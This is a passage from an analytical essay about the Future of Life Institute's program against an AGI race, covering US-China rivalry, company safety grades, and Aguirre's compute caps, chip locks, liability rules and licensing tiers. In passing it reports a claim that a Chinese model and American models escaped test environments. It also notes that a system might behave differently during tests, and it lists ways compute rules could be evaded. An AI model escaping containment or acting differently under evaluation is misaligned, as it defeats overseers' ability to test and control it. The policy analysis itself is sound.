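The best argument for the entente is that *q* is not fixed. A coalition that is far ahead can slow down near the end to work on safety without being overtaken, whereas two closely matched racers cannot. Mowshowitz, who opposes building superintelligence on current plans, acknowledges that a lead has some value. In December 2026, he wrote about advances in breaking cryptography and warned that some discoveries by AI could have terrifying consequences, especially if US companies with closed models did not have a large lead.

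But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause even though its country was ahead of its rivals, which is a bad sign. The entente would also have to resist pressure from its own companies, which compete with each other. Restrictions on chip exports could preserve a lead without rapid AI development, so the argument for having a lead supports only part of Amodei's plan.

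Amodei has since moved some way toward the institute's position. He signed the July 2026 employees' letter and has written two essays titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Mowshowitz, in the second essay he proposed five elements for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken on its own.

### Would China stop?

The most common objection to the institute's position is that China would keep developing AGI if the United States stopped. Tegmark replies that the Chinese government cares intensely about staying in control and has no reason to let a company build something that could overthrow it. On this view, the two countries don't have to trust each other at first, because each would restrict its own companies to protect itself. They could then pressure everyone else.

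Some evidence supports this. Mowshowitz notes that Dan Wang, a writer on China's technology, expects its government to crack down on AI, and in November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that some joint guardrails were needed. One of Newport's readers said that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had escaped from a test environment, as American models have. If the reader is right, Chinese developers have already seen a small example of the problem Tegmark describes.

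Still, a government that fears losing control of AI at home may also fear an American superintelligence, and it may rate its own chances of keeping control higher than Tegmark does. The reply works only if China's leaders accept step 3 of the argument, and a general commitment to human control does not show that they do. The institute also needs a way to detect cheating, which is one reason it wants to cap the computation AI developers may use.

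### Is superintelligence coming at all?

Newport rejects the argument at an earlier point, because he believes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible. He also believes that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. AI companies reply that their models will work out the missing steps by improving themselves. Newport calls this a warmed-over version of an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s, and says it lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without dealing with the technical details.

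Another reader, whose comment Newport posted, went further and argued that superintelligence is impossible. Mathematicians have proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the reader concluded that machines would always need human help with some questions. This would matter if a superintelligence had to be infallible, but the institute's definition only requires it to outperform people, who also make mistakes, on essentially all cognitive tasks.

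Newport's own objection is more serious, but events in 2026 have weakened it. A reader pointed out how quickly models had improved on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The best models scored below 2% early in the year. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month. Neither result shows that AI can run its own research, but both make it harder to argue that language models are many major innovations away from matching the best human thinkers.

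Anthropic also warned investors, in a revised filing for its public share offering, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as reported in *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies selling shares have a reason to sound impressive, but they also face legal liability for misleading investors, so the warning deserves more weight than an executive's prediction in an interview.

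The race could be harmful even if Newport is right. He thinks a belief in superintelligence makes companies careless about the damage they do while pursuing it, and he expects more "cyber mayhem" if they continue. He wants somebody to intervene, though without abandoning AI research or giving up the lead to China. He cites systems that play games, study proteins and drive cars as impressive AI that has little to do with language models, and the institute would count many of these as tools. He therefore accepts much of the institute's conclusion while rejecting its main premise.

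### Grading the companies

The institute applies its argument to individual companies through its AI Safety Index, a report card it has published since 2024. Its staff collect evidence from company documents, outside research and a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts awards grades. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

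Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers) scored lower. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. These grades predate the edition the institute published in summer 2026.

The low marks for existential safety fit the argument against racing, since even the companies with the best general practices had no convincing plan for controlling what they were trying to build. But the index depends heavily on what companies disclose, and Google DeepMind complained in 2025 that an earlier edition did not reflect all of its safety work. The institute also chooses the questions and campaigns against the products these companies hope to build, which creates a risk of bias that independent graders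 reduce but cannot remove.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

In November 2026 the institute's leaders joined an attack on Anthropic, one of the two companies at the top of that ranking. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on November 18, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

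The Center for AI Safety probably organized the statement, as Constantin says. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes it only as having "joined" the coalition, but the website lists the center's email addresses as contacts, and Hendrycks, the center's director, has spoken for the signatories.

Three of the institute's senior figures signed: Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer. The other three founders are not among the roughly 90 people named on the website. One of them, Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic, and another, Krakovna, went to work for its competitor DeepMind. They may still have signed, since the website names only some of the signatories. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 by the evening of November 19.

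An unusually broad coalition signed the statement. It included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the leaders of several groups that want to pause AI. Guillaume Verdon also signed, but he founded a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible and is unlikely to share the institute's objection to racing. The signatories share a distrust of a company that, in Hendrycks's words, "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The statement does not call for a pause or a limit on AI, so it is poor evidence of support for the institute's program.

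The charges vary in strength. Anthropic does warn about self-improving AI while working at the frontier, and it says in its share filing that a dramatic acceleration may be close. The weakening of its safety policy is also well documented. The evidence for the lobbying charge is more mixed. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that would have softened a California safety bill, SB 1047, but later judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a less demanding California law, SB 53.

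The latest dispute about lobbying concerned a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices, and that leaked in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put into legal language policies that Anthropic had advocated for months, and did not contain everything it wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that people take a draft bill to be what a company is asking for. He thought Anthropic had opened the negotiations with terms he would have rejected even as a compromise.

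Anthropic has defended itself against similar accusations. According to a City AM headline, it claimed in September, after Coxon's resignation, to have the strongest safeguards. In late November Amodei replied at length on social media to critics who said the company planned to hand power over to AI. Its underlying defense, as Coxon described it, is that somebody will build this technology, so a careful company should be among the first. In the model above, Anthropic believes that it would have a higher *q* than its rivals.

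Nate Soares, who signed the statement, takes that defense seriously in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, which he posted as So8res (2026). He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the group that Karnofsky criticized in 2012. He admits he is not sure what a company should do if it really cannot stop the race, but he argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. By that standard, Amodei's public support for pacing AI development counts in Anthropic's favor. The draft bill counts against it, because Cimino said the company was still working out whether it could turn the ideas about pacing into policy language.

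## How would its program stop AGI from being built?

If the United States and China agreed to stop racing, each would want to verify that the other had stopped. In "How to not build AGI," the eighth chapter of his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes to solve this by measuring and limiting computation, which is much harder to hide than software. Companies would have to account for the compute they use, and governments would cap it. Developers of the most dangerous systems would face stricter liability, and regulators would license AI in tiers based on risk.

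Aguirre wants the caps to prevent superintelligence. He admits that a cap is too blunt to stop AGI unless it is quite low, so he relies on liability and licensing for that. Even under those rules, a developer could lawfully build AGI after convincing a regulator that it was safe. He hopes companies will choose not to try until they can control the result.

### Control through chips

The plan depends on the fact that only a few companies produce the specialized chips needed to train very large neural networks, which is the only known way to make powerful general AI. ASML alone makes the machines that etch the chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them, and a few firms, such as Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. Anyone can copy a program for almost nothing and send it across a border, but chips are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, and Aguirre compares them to enriched uranium.

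Chips are easier to control than uranium in one way, because their makers can build locks into them. A modern phone runs only approved system software, and its owner can disable it remotely if it is stolen. An AI chip could similarly hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could then check what the chip was doing and decide whether to let it continue.

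*Keep the Future Human* lists several controls of this kind. The governor could locate a chip by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that returns a signed message within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometers. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop after a set amount of computation until the governor renewed its license. Other controls could limit how fast a model runs, or produce proof of the code, data and compute used in a training run.

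The governor could therefore stop a company that broke the rules by withholding its next license, without a court first ruling against the company. Aguirre suggests that several governors could share this power, with a minimum number of them required to sign each license.

A lock on a data center would have to withstand more than a lock on a phone. A phone's lock protects the owner from a thief, who usually has little time or equipment, whereas a data center's lock would work against the owner, and a government that owns one may have years and a well-equipped laboratory. Aguirre believes that existing chips already have the features needed for a first version, and that monitors could work from remote readings without seeing a company's models or data. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, are more pessimistic. In *An International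 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), they point out that owners could refuse to update their chips' software, and they think inspectors will at first need continuing physical access. Aguirre's version may well be enough for a US company that has a lot to lose by breaking the law, but it is probably too weak for a government that wants to cheat.

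### What counts as compute

Aguirre wants standards bodies, starting with the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, to define compute so that governments can cap it. Companies would then report to a regulator any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or ran at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The second figure corresponded to a cluster of about 1,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that was common at the time, or about $5 million worth of Nvidia's newest chips. At first, companies would submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Eventually, each model output would carry a cryptographically certified compute total.

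The counting method in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* includes every computation that could have changed an AI model's output, such as preparing the data, training the model and fine-tuning it. If another AI system wrote some of the training data, that system's training counts too. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP training a large model, then spends another 10²⁶ FLOP training a small one on the large model's answers. The small model's official total is at least 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without this rule, a company could pass a large model's abilities on to a small one and report only the small model's training run.

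There are two exceptions, and both are easy to exploit. The chain ends wherever a person has significantly changed the input, and trial models that people discard don't count. A company could hire people to rework machine-written data just enough to restart the count, or train twenty models, have a manager choose the best and report only that one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities like these can undermine laws based on compute thresholds.

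They also want accounting rules that do not discourage companies from reducing risk. Aguirre's rule could discourage them, because fine-tuning adds to a model's total even when it is meant to make the model safer. A developer close to the cap would have to choose between more safety training and more training of other kinds. Exempting safety training would remove this problem, but it would give companies a reason to label as much of their training as possible as safety work.

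The speed of AI hardware can vary by a factor of ten or more with the precision of the arithmetic, as Aguirre notes, so even a FLOP is not quite a fixed unit. He proposes counting in 16-bit operations and agreeing on conversion rates for other precisions.

### The two caps

Aguirre would start with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on running a system. Each country that hosts AI systems would write these limits into law. Dividing one by the other shows how they relate:

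10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP/s = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

A cluster working at the running cap would therefore reach the training cap in just under four months. It would need about 100,000 H100s running at full speed, or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. Real training runs don't use their chips' full capacity, so Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a figure of at least 200,000 chips for a run of this size.

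The rate limit applies only to running models, so a company could finish training sooner by using a larger cluster. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At full speed, it could use up a model's training allowance in about 17 days.

OpenAI's o3 illustrates the purpose of the running cap. Aguirre thinks o3 needs about 10²⁰ FLOP/s to solve visual puzzles as fast as a competent person, so the cap would have limited a system that reasons as inefficiently as o3 to about human speed.

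A more efficient model could do far more within the same limit. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to handle text as fast as a person, so the cap would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies of it to work together on one project. If each copy had an expert's skills, the group would come close to Aguirre's description of full AGI, which he compares to the combined intelligence of a large collection of top human experts. Models are also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

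The chapter and the appendixes also differ on what the first cap covers. In the appendixes, it limits only the compute used for training. In the chapter, it limits all the compute that goes into an output, including the compute used to generate it. Under the chapter's wording, a model that used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in training would have only 10²⁶ left for any single job, which it would have to finish within 12 days if it ran at the speed limit. This would restrict long research projects by AI, which the appendixes' wording would not restrict.

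### Who pays when an AI system does harm

The third part of the plan is legal liability. In the United States, someone harmed by a product or service normally has to show that a particular company was at fault. Aguirre wants "strict" liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, so their makers would owe damages even if they had been careful. He also wants liability to be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the whole loss from any of the companies responsible.

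Suppose an AI agent empties a small firm's bank account. One company trained the model, another turned it into an agent, and a third ran it on its servers. Under ordinary rules, the firm would have to work out which of them made the mistake, although even the developers may not understand why the agent did it. Under Aguirre's rules, the firm could sue any of the three for the full amount and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. People who only use an AI system would not be liable in this way.

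US courts already treat some activities, such as transporting explosives or radioactive waste, as abnormally dangerous, and Aguirre wants legislators to add AGI to the list. He expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines that big AI companies would hardly notice. He would therefore also make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

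A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was reliably safe and controllable. An approved auditor or agency would check the evidence. Small systems would also qualify if their compute fell below a threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps, and a credible estimate would be enough to show this. That gives companies an incentive to report their compute honestly. But a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude many leading models from this exemption. Epoch AI dates the first model above that level to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027.

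Legislators could strengthen liability faster than they could pass new regulation. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law, whereas developers are already liable for some of the damage they cause, and legislators would only have to clarify and extend those rules. But companies pay damages only after the harm is done. A company cannot compensate people for a catastrophe larger than its assets, and nobody could sue after losing control of a superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks and treats it mainly as a stopgap until regulation arrives.

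### The tiers

Aguirre proposes a regulatory agency, probably a new one, that would work somewhat like the bodies that approve aircraft and medicines. It would sort AI systems by how many of the three properties they have to a high degree, with a separate top tier for systems above the caps. The table summarizes the version of these tiers in *Keep the Future Human*.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
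|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus controllability, cybersecurity, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
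| RT-4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A developer without the required approval could not release its system in the country concerned. The rules would also cover systems whose weights anyone can download, and assessors would have to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. A downloadable AGI probably could not have a permanent kill switch, so the rules would in practice forbid downloadable AGI.

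Under the first four tiers, a developer has to know before training which tier its system will be in, but Aguirre stresses that training produces abilities nobody predicted. A company might register a model as RT-2 and find that it had built an RT-3 system. It could not release the model without a new safety case, but it would already have an AGI on its servers. Aguirre warns elsewhere in the chapter that the pressure to use such a system would be enormous, and that somebody might leak or steal it. A compute cap avoids this problem because a company can estimate a training run's compute before starting it.

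Regulators would also struggle to agree on which general systems match experts broadly enough to count as strong in intelligence. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis puts it at or above expert level in at least some mathematics. But in a November 2026 test included in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried tasks from the organization's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A company could cite Epoch AI's test to argue for RT-2, while its critics could cite the proof to argue for RT-3.

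### Have AI models already passed the training cap?

When Aguirre published his caps, the training cap was higher than the total for any existing model. It is now nearly equal to the largest reported total. OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ calculations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a *New York Times* article. Bhatia also reports that this is more than 50 million times the total for GPT-1, which implies at least 9 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI lists a smaller run, xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known.

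On these figures, no model with a public estimate has clearly passed the cap, but GPT-6 Astra came within about 10% of it. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the gap would close in less than a month. Aguirre's method also counts the training compute of earlier models used to write training data, a common practice among AI developers. If OpenAI did this, GPT-6 Astra may already be over the cap.

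No government has adopted the cap, so this does not show that it has failed. Adopting it now would freeze training roughly where it is, which is what the institute wants. But that would be much harder politically than it looked in March 2025, when the cap left every company room to grow. The New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion, and its owners would have a strong reason to fight a rule that limited each model to 17 days of the center's training capacity.

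Aguirre calls his numbers starting points that governments could adjust. In the September 2024 version of his essay, the caps were 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Six months later he had raised the first tenfold and the second ten-thousandfold. The change was arguably justified, because reasoning models had shown in the meantime how much compute a useful tool might need. But the caps would do little to restrain the industry if they were raised whenever companies approached them, and governments would face far more pressure to raise them than Aguirre does.

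### Better algorithms and scattered chips

Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, so under a compute cap, it would have counted as the less dangerous model. Epoch AI believes GPT-5 took less compute partly because OpenAI was getting better returns from the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason.

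The more general problem is that researchers keep finding algorithms that need less compute for the same ability. If these improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of *g* each year, a cap fixed at *C* will, after *t* years, allow a system that would originally have needed *C* × *gᵗ*. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition that found a *g* of 2.5, and Scher and colleagues use 3. At these rates, a company training with 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026 can build a system that would have needed five to seven times as much compute when Aguirre published the cap.

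The international agency in Aguirre's plan could respond by lowering the cap. To hold abilities constant with *g* at 3, it would have to divide the cap by more than 700 over six years. Aguirre also cites a finding that the price of a given amount of computing performance falls by about 30% a year, so the $5 million cluster at his reporting threshold would cost about $140,000 after a decade. If regulators also cut that threshold to a third each year to keep up with better algorithms, by then it would be below the speed of a single good gaming graphics card, and a rule that at first covered a few large companies would cover computers in people's homes.

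Aguirre acknowledges that a compute limit might not stay useful for long, and that governments might eventually have to regulate risks and abilities directly. He argues that the limit would still be valuable because the delay would give people time to work out how to control AI. He responds to concerns about surveillance by saying that only a few companies would have to provide data, and that their monitoring software could be open to inspection. He accepts that his plan resembles a nationalization of computing power, but thinks it would be much safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

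A developer could also try to evade the training cap by splitting the work across many sites. Aguirre's strictest monitoring applies to clusters of at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with fast connections between their chips. A hundred clusters just below that speed could together reach the cap in about 116 days without triggering it. The accounting rules would still apply, since they count computation at every site, but someone would have to discover that the clusters were training a single model.

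He responds that training a large model currently requires very fast links between chips, which makes scattered training slow, and that chips could be limited to connecting only with approved partners. The first point may not hold for long. Epoch AI expects that training runs will soon reach the longest duration that makes economic sense, about nine months, and that developers may respond by spreading them across more clusters. The limit on connections is the better protection, but it works only on chips that have it.

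Another weakness of the running cap is that FLOP/s is becoming a worse measure of what hardware can do. A chip's memory and its connections to other chips also affect how well it runs AI agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### A stricter prohibition

In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but it did not describe how a prohibition would work. Scher and colleagues, who do not work for the institute, tried to supply those details in a draft international agreement. Their plan is considerably stricter than Aguirre's.

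| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training prohibited above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Lighter rules start at | 10²⁵ FLOP (registration) | 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring) |
| Limit on running a system | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | No number, and existing models stay in use |
| Chips under close control | Clusters of about 1,000 H100s | Any group larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent |
| Research on better algorithms | Mostly free | Restricted if it advances general AI |
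| Who sets the limits | An international agency and its members | A council led by the United States and China |

Their training limit is a thousand times lower, and some models were already above it when they proposed it. They cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used about a thousand times their limit. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low.

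The rule about 16 chips follows from the same caution. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running unmonitored at full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, but about two years to reach the absolute limit. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to find most of the world's AI chips, including those already sold. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

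The biggest difference concerns research. Aguirre suggests banning some intrinsically dangerous projects, such as AI that can improve itself autonomously, but otherwise leaves scientists free to look for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would reluctantly restrict that work. They argue that if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, no limit on hardware can stay effective, and that a sudden discovery would be worse because nobody could prepare for it. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

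This argument is persuasive, and it shows the main gap in Aguirre's plan, which is that a permanent compute cap without limits on research can only delay superintelligence. But restricting research would be very hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues are reassured that few people have the right skills (thousands or tens of thousands, by their estimate), and would check on them with interviews and whistleblower programs. That was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. If AI models do a growing share of the research, inspectors can no longer track it by tracking people. They would have to monitor what existing models are doing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on running AI would be more invasive than controls on training it.

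States that defied the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. Members could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project, which the paper compares to past interventions to stop the spread of weapons. Aguirre's sanctions are milder. Countries outside his agreement would lose access to advanced chips, while members would get technical help.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI and the US lead, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. But they argue that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to freedom. They also concede that there is not yet the political will for their plan, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase trust and transparency.

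### From a US pause to a global limit

Aguirre's plan also has stages, in the same order as in his 2024 version: a pause at the US government's request, American rules on registration and chips within about a year, and then an agreement with China and other chip-making countries. The first stage would need action only from the US president. The request would also cover foreign companies that do business in the United States or use chips made there. The government would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. The plan models its eventual international agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

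He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a more centralized proposal that would put all frontier development under a single international body, though he thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal.

Aguirre's sequence is weakest between the US pause and the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause, which is half the time Aguirre allows for the American rules alone. The threat to lift the pause could help by giving China a reason to negotiate quickly, but it would be less effective if Chinese leaders thought they could overtake the United States before US development resumed.

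China's shortage of computing power makes this less likely, at least for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Caps at Aguirre's level would therefore restrict American companies first and leave Chinese ones room to grow, which might make it easier to persuade China's government than America's to accept them. But the gap may not last. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's stock of AI computing power has more than tripled each year since 2022. The Horinger data center also runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, so no American supplier could switch it off, and the caps would apply there only if China agreed to enforce them.

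## What would it build instead?

Compute caps, licenses and liability only restrict what companies may build. The ninth chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, "Engineering the future", describes what he wants them to build instead. He argues that tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI", and he developed the argument in a May 2026 essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. His claim is most convincing for scientific tools such as AlphaFold and least convincing for jobs that consist of taking many actions, where businesses are already turning to AI agents.

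### Kinds of tool AI

The safest tools are strong in only one of Aguirre's three properties. His examples are an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous; a small language model, which is general; and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which is highly capable. He also wants companies to keep building riskier and more useful tools, such as "oracles", which are smart, general systems that answer questions but take no actions.

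Many designs fall between narrow and general AI. For example, a developer with a fixed compute budget could spend half of it training a general model and the other half making that model superhuman at a few tasks. Under Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, each half would be about as much compute as xAI used to train Grok 4, so such a tool could be very powerful.

His most ambitious design is a composite system, which joins several AI models and ordinary software in a way people can follow. In a hospital, for example, one model might read scans, another might search the medical literature, and a conventional program might check doses, while a doctor reviews each result before choosing a treatment. Even if nobody understands how the individual models work, none is close to AGI. Only the whole system is both highly general and highly capable. *Keep the Future Human* credits earlier versions of this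 idea to the researchers Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple.

Aguirre accepts that a composite may take more engineering than a single huge network. He thinks compute caps would help by ruling out the huge network. He also wants the parts to communicate in ways people can read, even if a less readable code would be more efficient.

### Proving that a tool stays under control

Aguirre says meaningful control requires people to be closely involved in what the system does and to make the important decisions themselves. It also requires the system's maker to guarantee limits on what the system does alone. By a guarantee he means a justified numerical estimate of how likely something is to happen, like the failure rates that engineers publish for other dangerous machines.

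Testing is a slow way to get such a number. To be 95% confident that an AI system ignores its off-switch less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. Even then, the result would mean little if the system behaved differently during tests.

Aguirre therefore hopes for mathematical proof. A developer would first state a property exactly, for example that the program halts within one second of receiving a stop signal from an authorized person. The developer would then prove that the code has it for every possible input, and a computer would check the proof. Such proofs were still short and simple in March 2025, but he expected AI to make much longer ones possible.

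A large neural network is a bad first candidate for proof, since nobody can yet say exactly what its billions of numbers do. A more realistic one is the "wrapper", the ordinary software that connects a model to the outside world. A proof could show that no payment leaves a bank without an employee's signature, whatever the model produces. But it would not rule out a persuasive model talking the employee into signing.

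The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that Aguirre was right about how long a proof AI would be able to write. Deciding what to prove is now the harder problem. "People remain in control" is much more difficult to state formally than "the program halts within one second", and a system could satisfy many narrow properties while still undermining the people who rely on it.

He wants the US government to pay for much of this research through an "Apollo project" for secure and trustworthy AI. The project would also develop security features for chips, rewrite existing software so that it is verifiably secure, and fund scientific research that uses AI. He prefers this to a "Manhattan project" for AGI. He thinks that a Manhattan project would hardly speed up American companies, which are already spending as fast as they can, and that it would probably prompt China to start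 its own.

### How big would the industry be?

Aguirre expects tool AI to be "an enormous industry". Smaller models would still need a lot of specialized hardware, and companies that could not make their models bigger would make them better and more varied. The high cost of running large models is already pushing companies to distill them into smaller, more specialized ones. He is baffled that venture capitalists would want AGI, because the companies that own it would eat their startups "as a snack".

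*Keep the Future Human* does not estimate the industry's size. The closest thing to an estimate is a remark by Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" if companies kept refining them. His guess is informal but plausible, because businesses usually take years to reorganize around a new technology. Even an enormous industry could disappoint its investors, however. Aguirre thinks companies are racing for the income from automating human labor, and makers of tools could not expect to collect most of it.

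Aguirre argues that workers would do better with tool AI. He cites the economist Anton Korinek, whose models suggest that productivity and wages both rise as AI takes over more parts of people's jobs, until it can do so much that companies no longer need the people and wages collapse. An accountant whose software does half the work can serve twice as many clients, but would not be needed if the software did all of it. If AI development stopped before that point, society would get much of the extra output without the collapse in wages. Even so, Aguirre thinks "huge labor displacement is still probable". He wants some form of universal basic income or assets, and payments to the people whose writing and other data AI companies use for training.

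Tool AI would bring other dangers. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon must now find and pay a team of chemists willing to break the law, but a capable AI model might do that work instead. Aguirre would therefore strictly limit which models the public can download, since users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. This could leave a few companies in control of AI, so he also suggests public and nonprofit AI developers, a public fund that owns shares in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

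He concludes that tools are "probably manageable", at least while they remain about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, as his own caps allowed. So his conclusion does not cover the most capable systems of December 2026, even if nobody has connected them to software that lets them act.

### Four races

*Pope Leo XIV on AI*, an issue of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, presents *A Better Path for AI* as a continuation of the Pro-Human AI Declaration that also includes the principles of *Keep the Future Human*. In the series, Aguirre describes four races to replace people: for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence. He had outlined the idea at the January 2026 conference in New Orleans that produced the declaration. According to a summary by Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum, he called AGI a race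 to replace human work and superintelligence a race for power.

The table sets each race beside earlier proposals from *Keep the Future Human* that would address it.

| Race | What companies compete for | Proposals in *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The time people spend with a product | Rules on privacy and manipulation; assistants that are loyal to their users |
| Attachment | People's emotional bonds with AI companions | Laws against AI systems that impersonate people |
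| Automation | The work that people now do for pay | Basic income or assets; payment for training data |
| Superintelligence | Power | Compute caps, licensing and international agreement |

The first two races fit awkwardly with the institute's definition of a tool. A chatbot that plays a girlfriend or therapist takes no actions in the world, so it is strong in at most two of the three properties and counts as tool AI. It can also run on a model too small for any compute cap to affect. To object to such a product, Aguirre has to consider its purpose as well as its capabilities.

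This may be why he now asks for "purpose-built" tools. The Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* lists his other remedies as liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. An external guardrail is a limit that does not depend on the model's good behavior, such as the wrapper that blocks unsigned payments.

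The launch announcement, which the blog Donline (2026) appears to have copied, divides the program into four parts. Two, compute limits and oversight that increases with risk, closely resemble the earlier essay's plan. The third is a vision of tool AI as "capable, economically competitive, and under genuine human control". The last is an "autonomy-responsibility framework", meant to give companies a financial reason to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents. Companies would not need that reason if tools were already fully competitive, so Aguirre's position makes more sense as a claim that tools would compete well if developers had to pay for the harm their agents do.

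### Does curing cancer require AGI?

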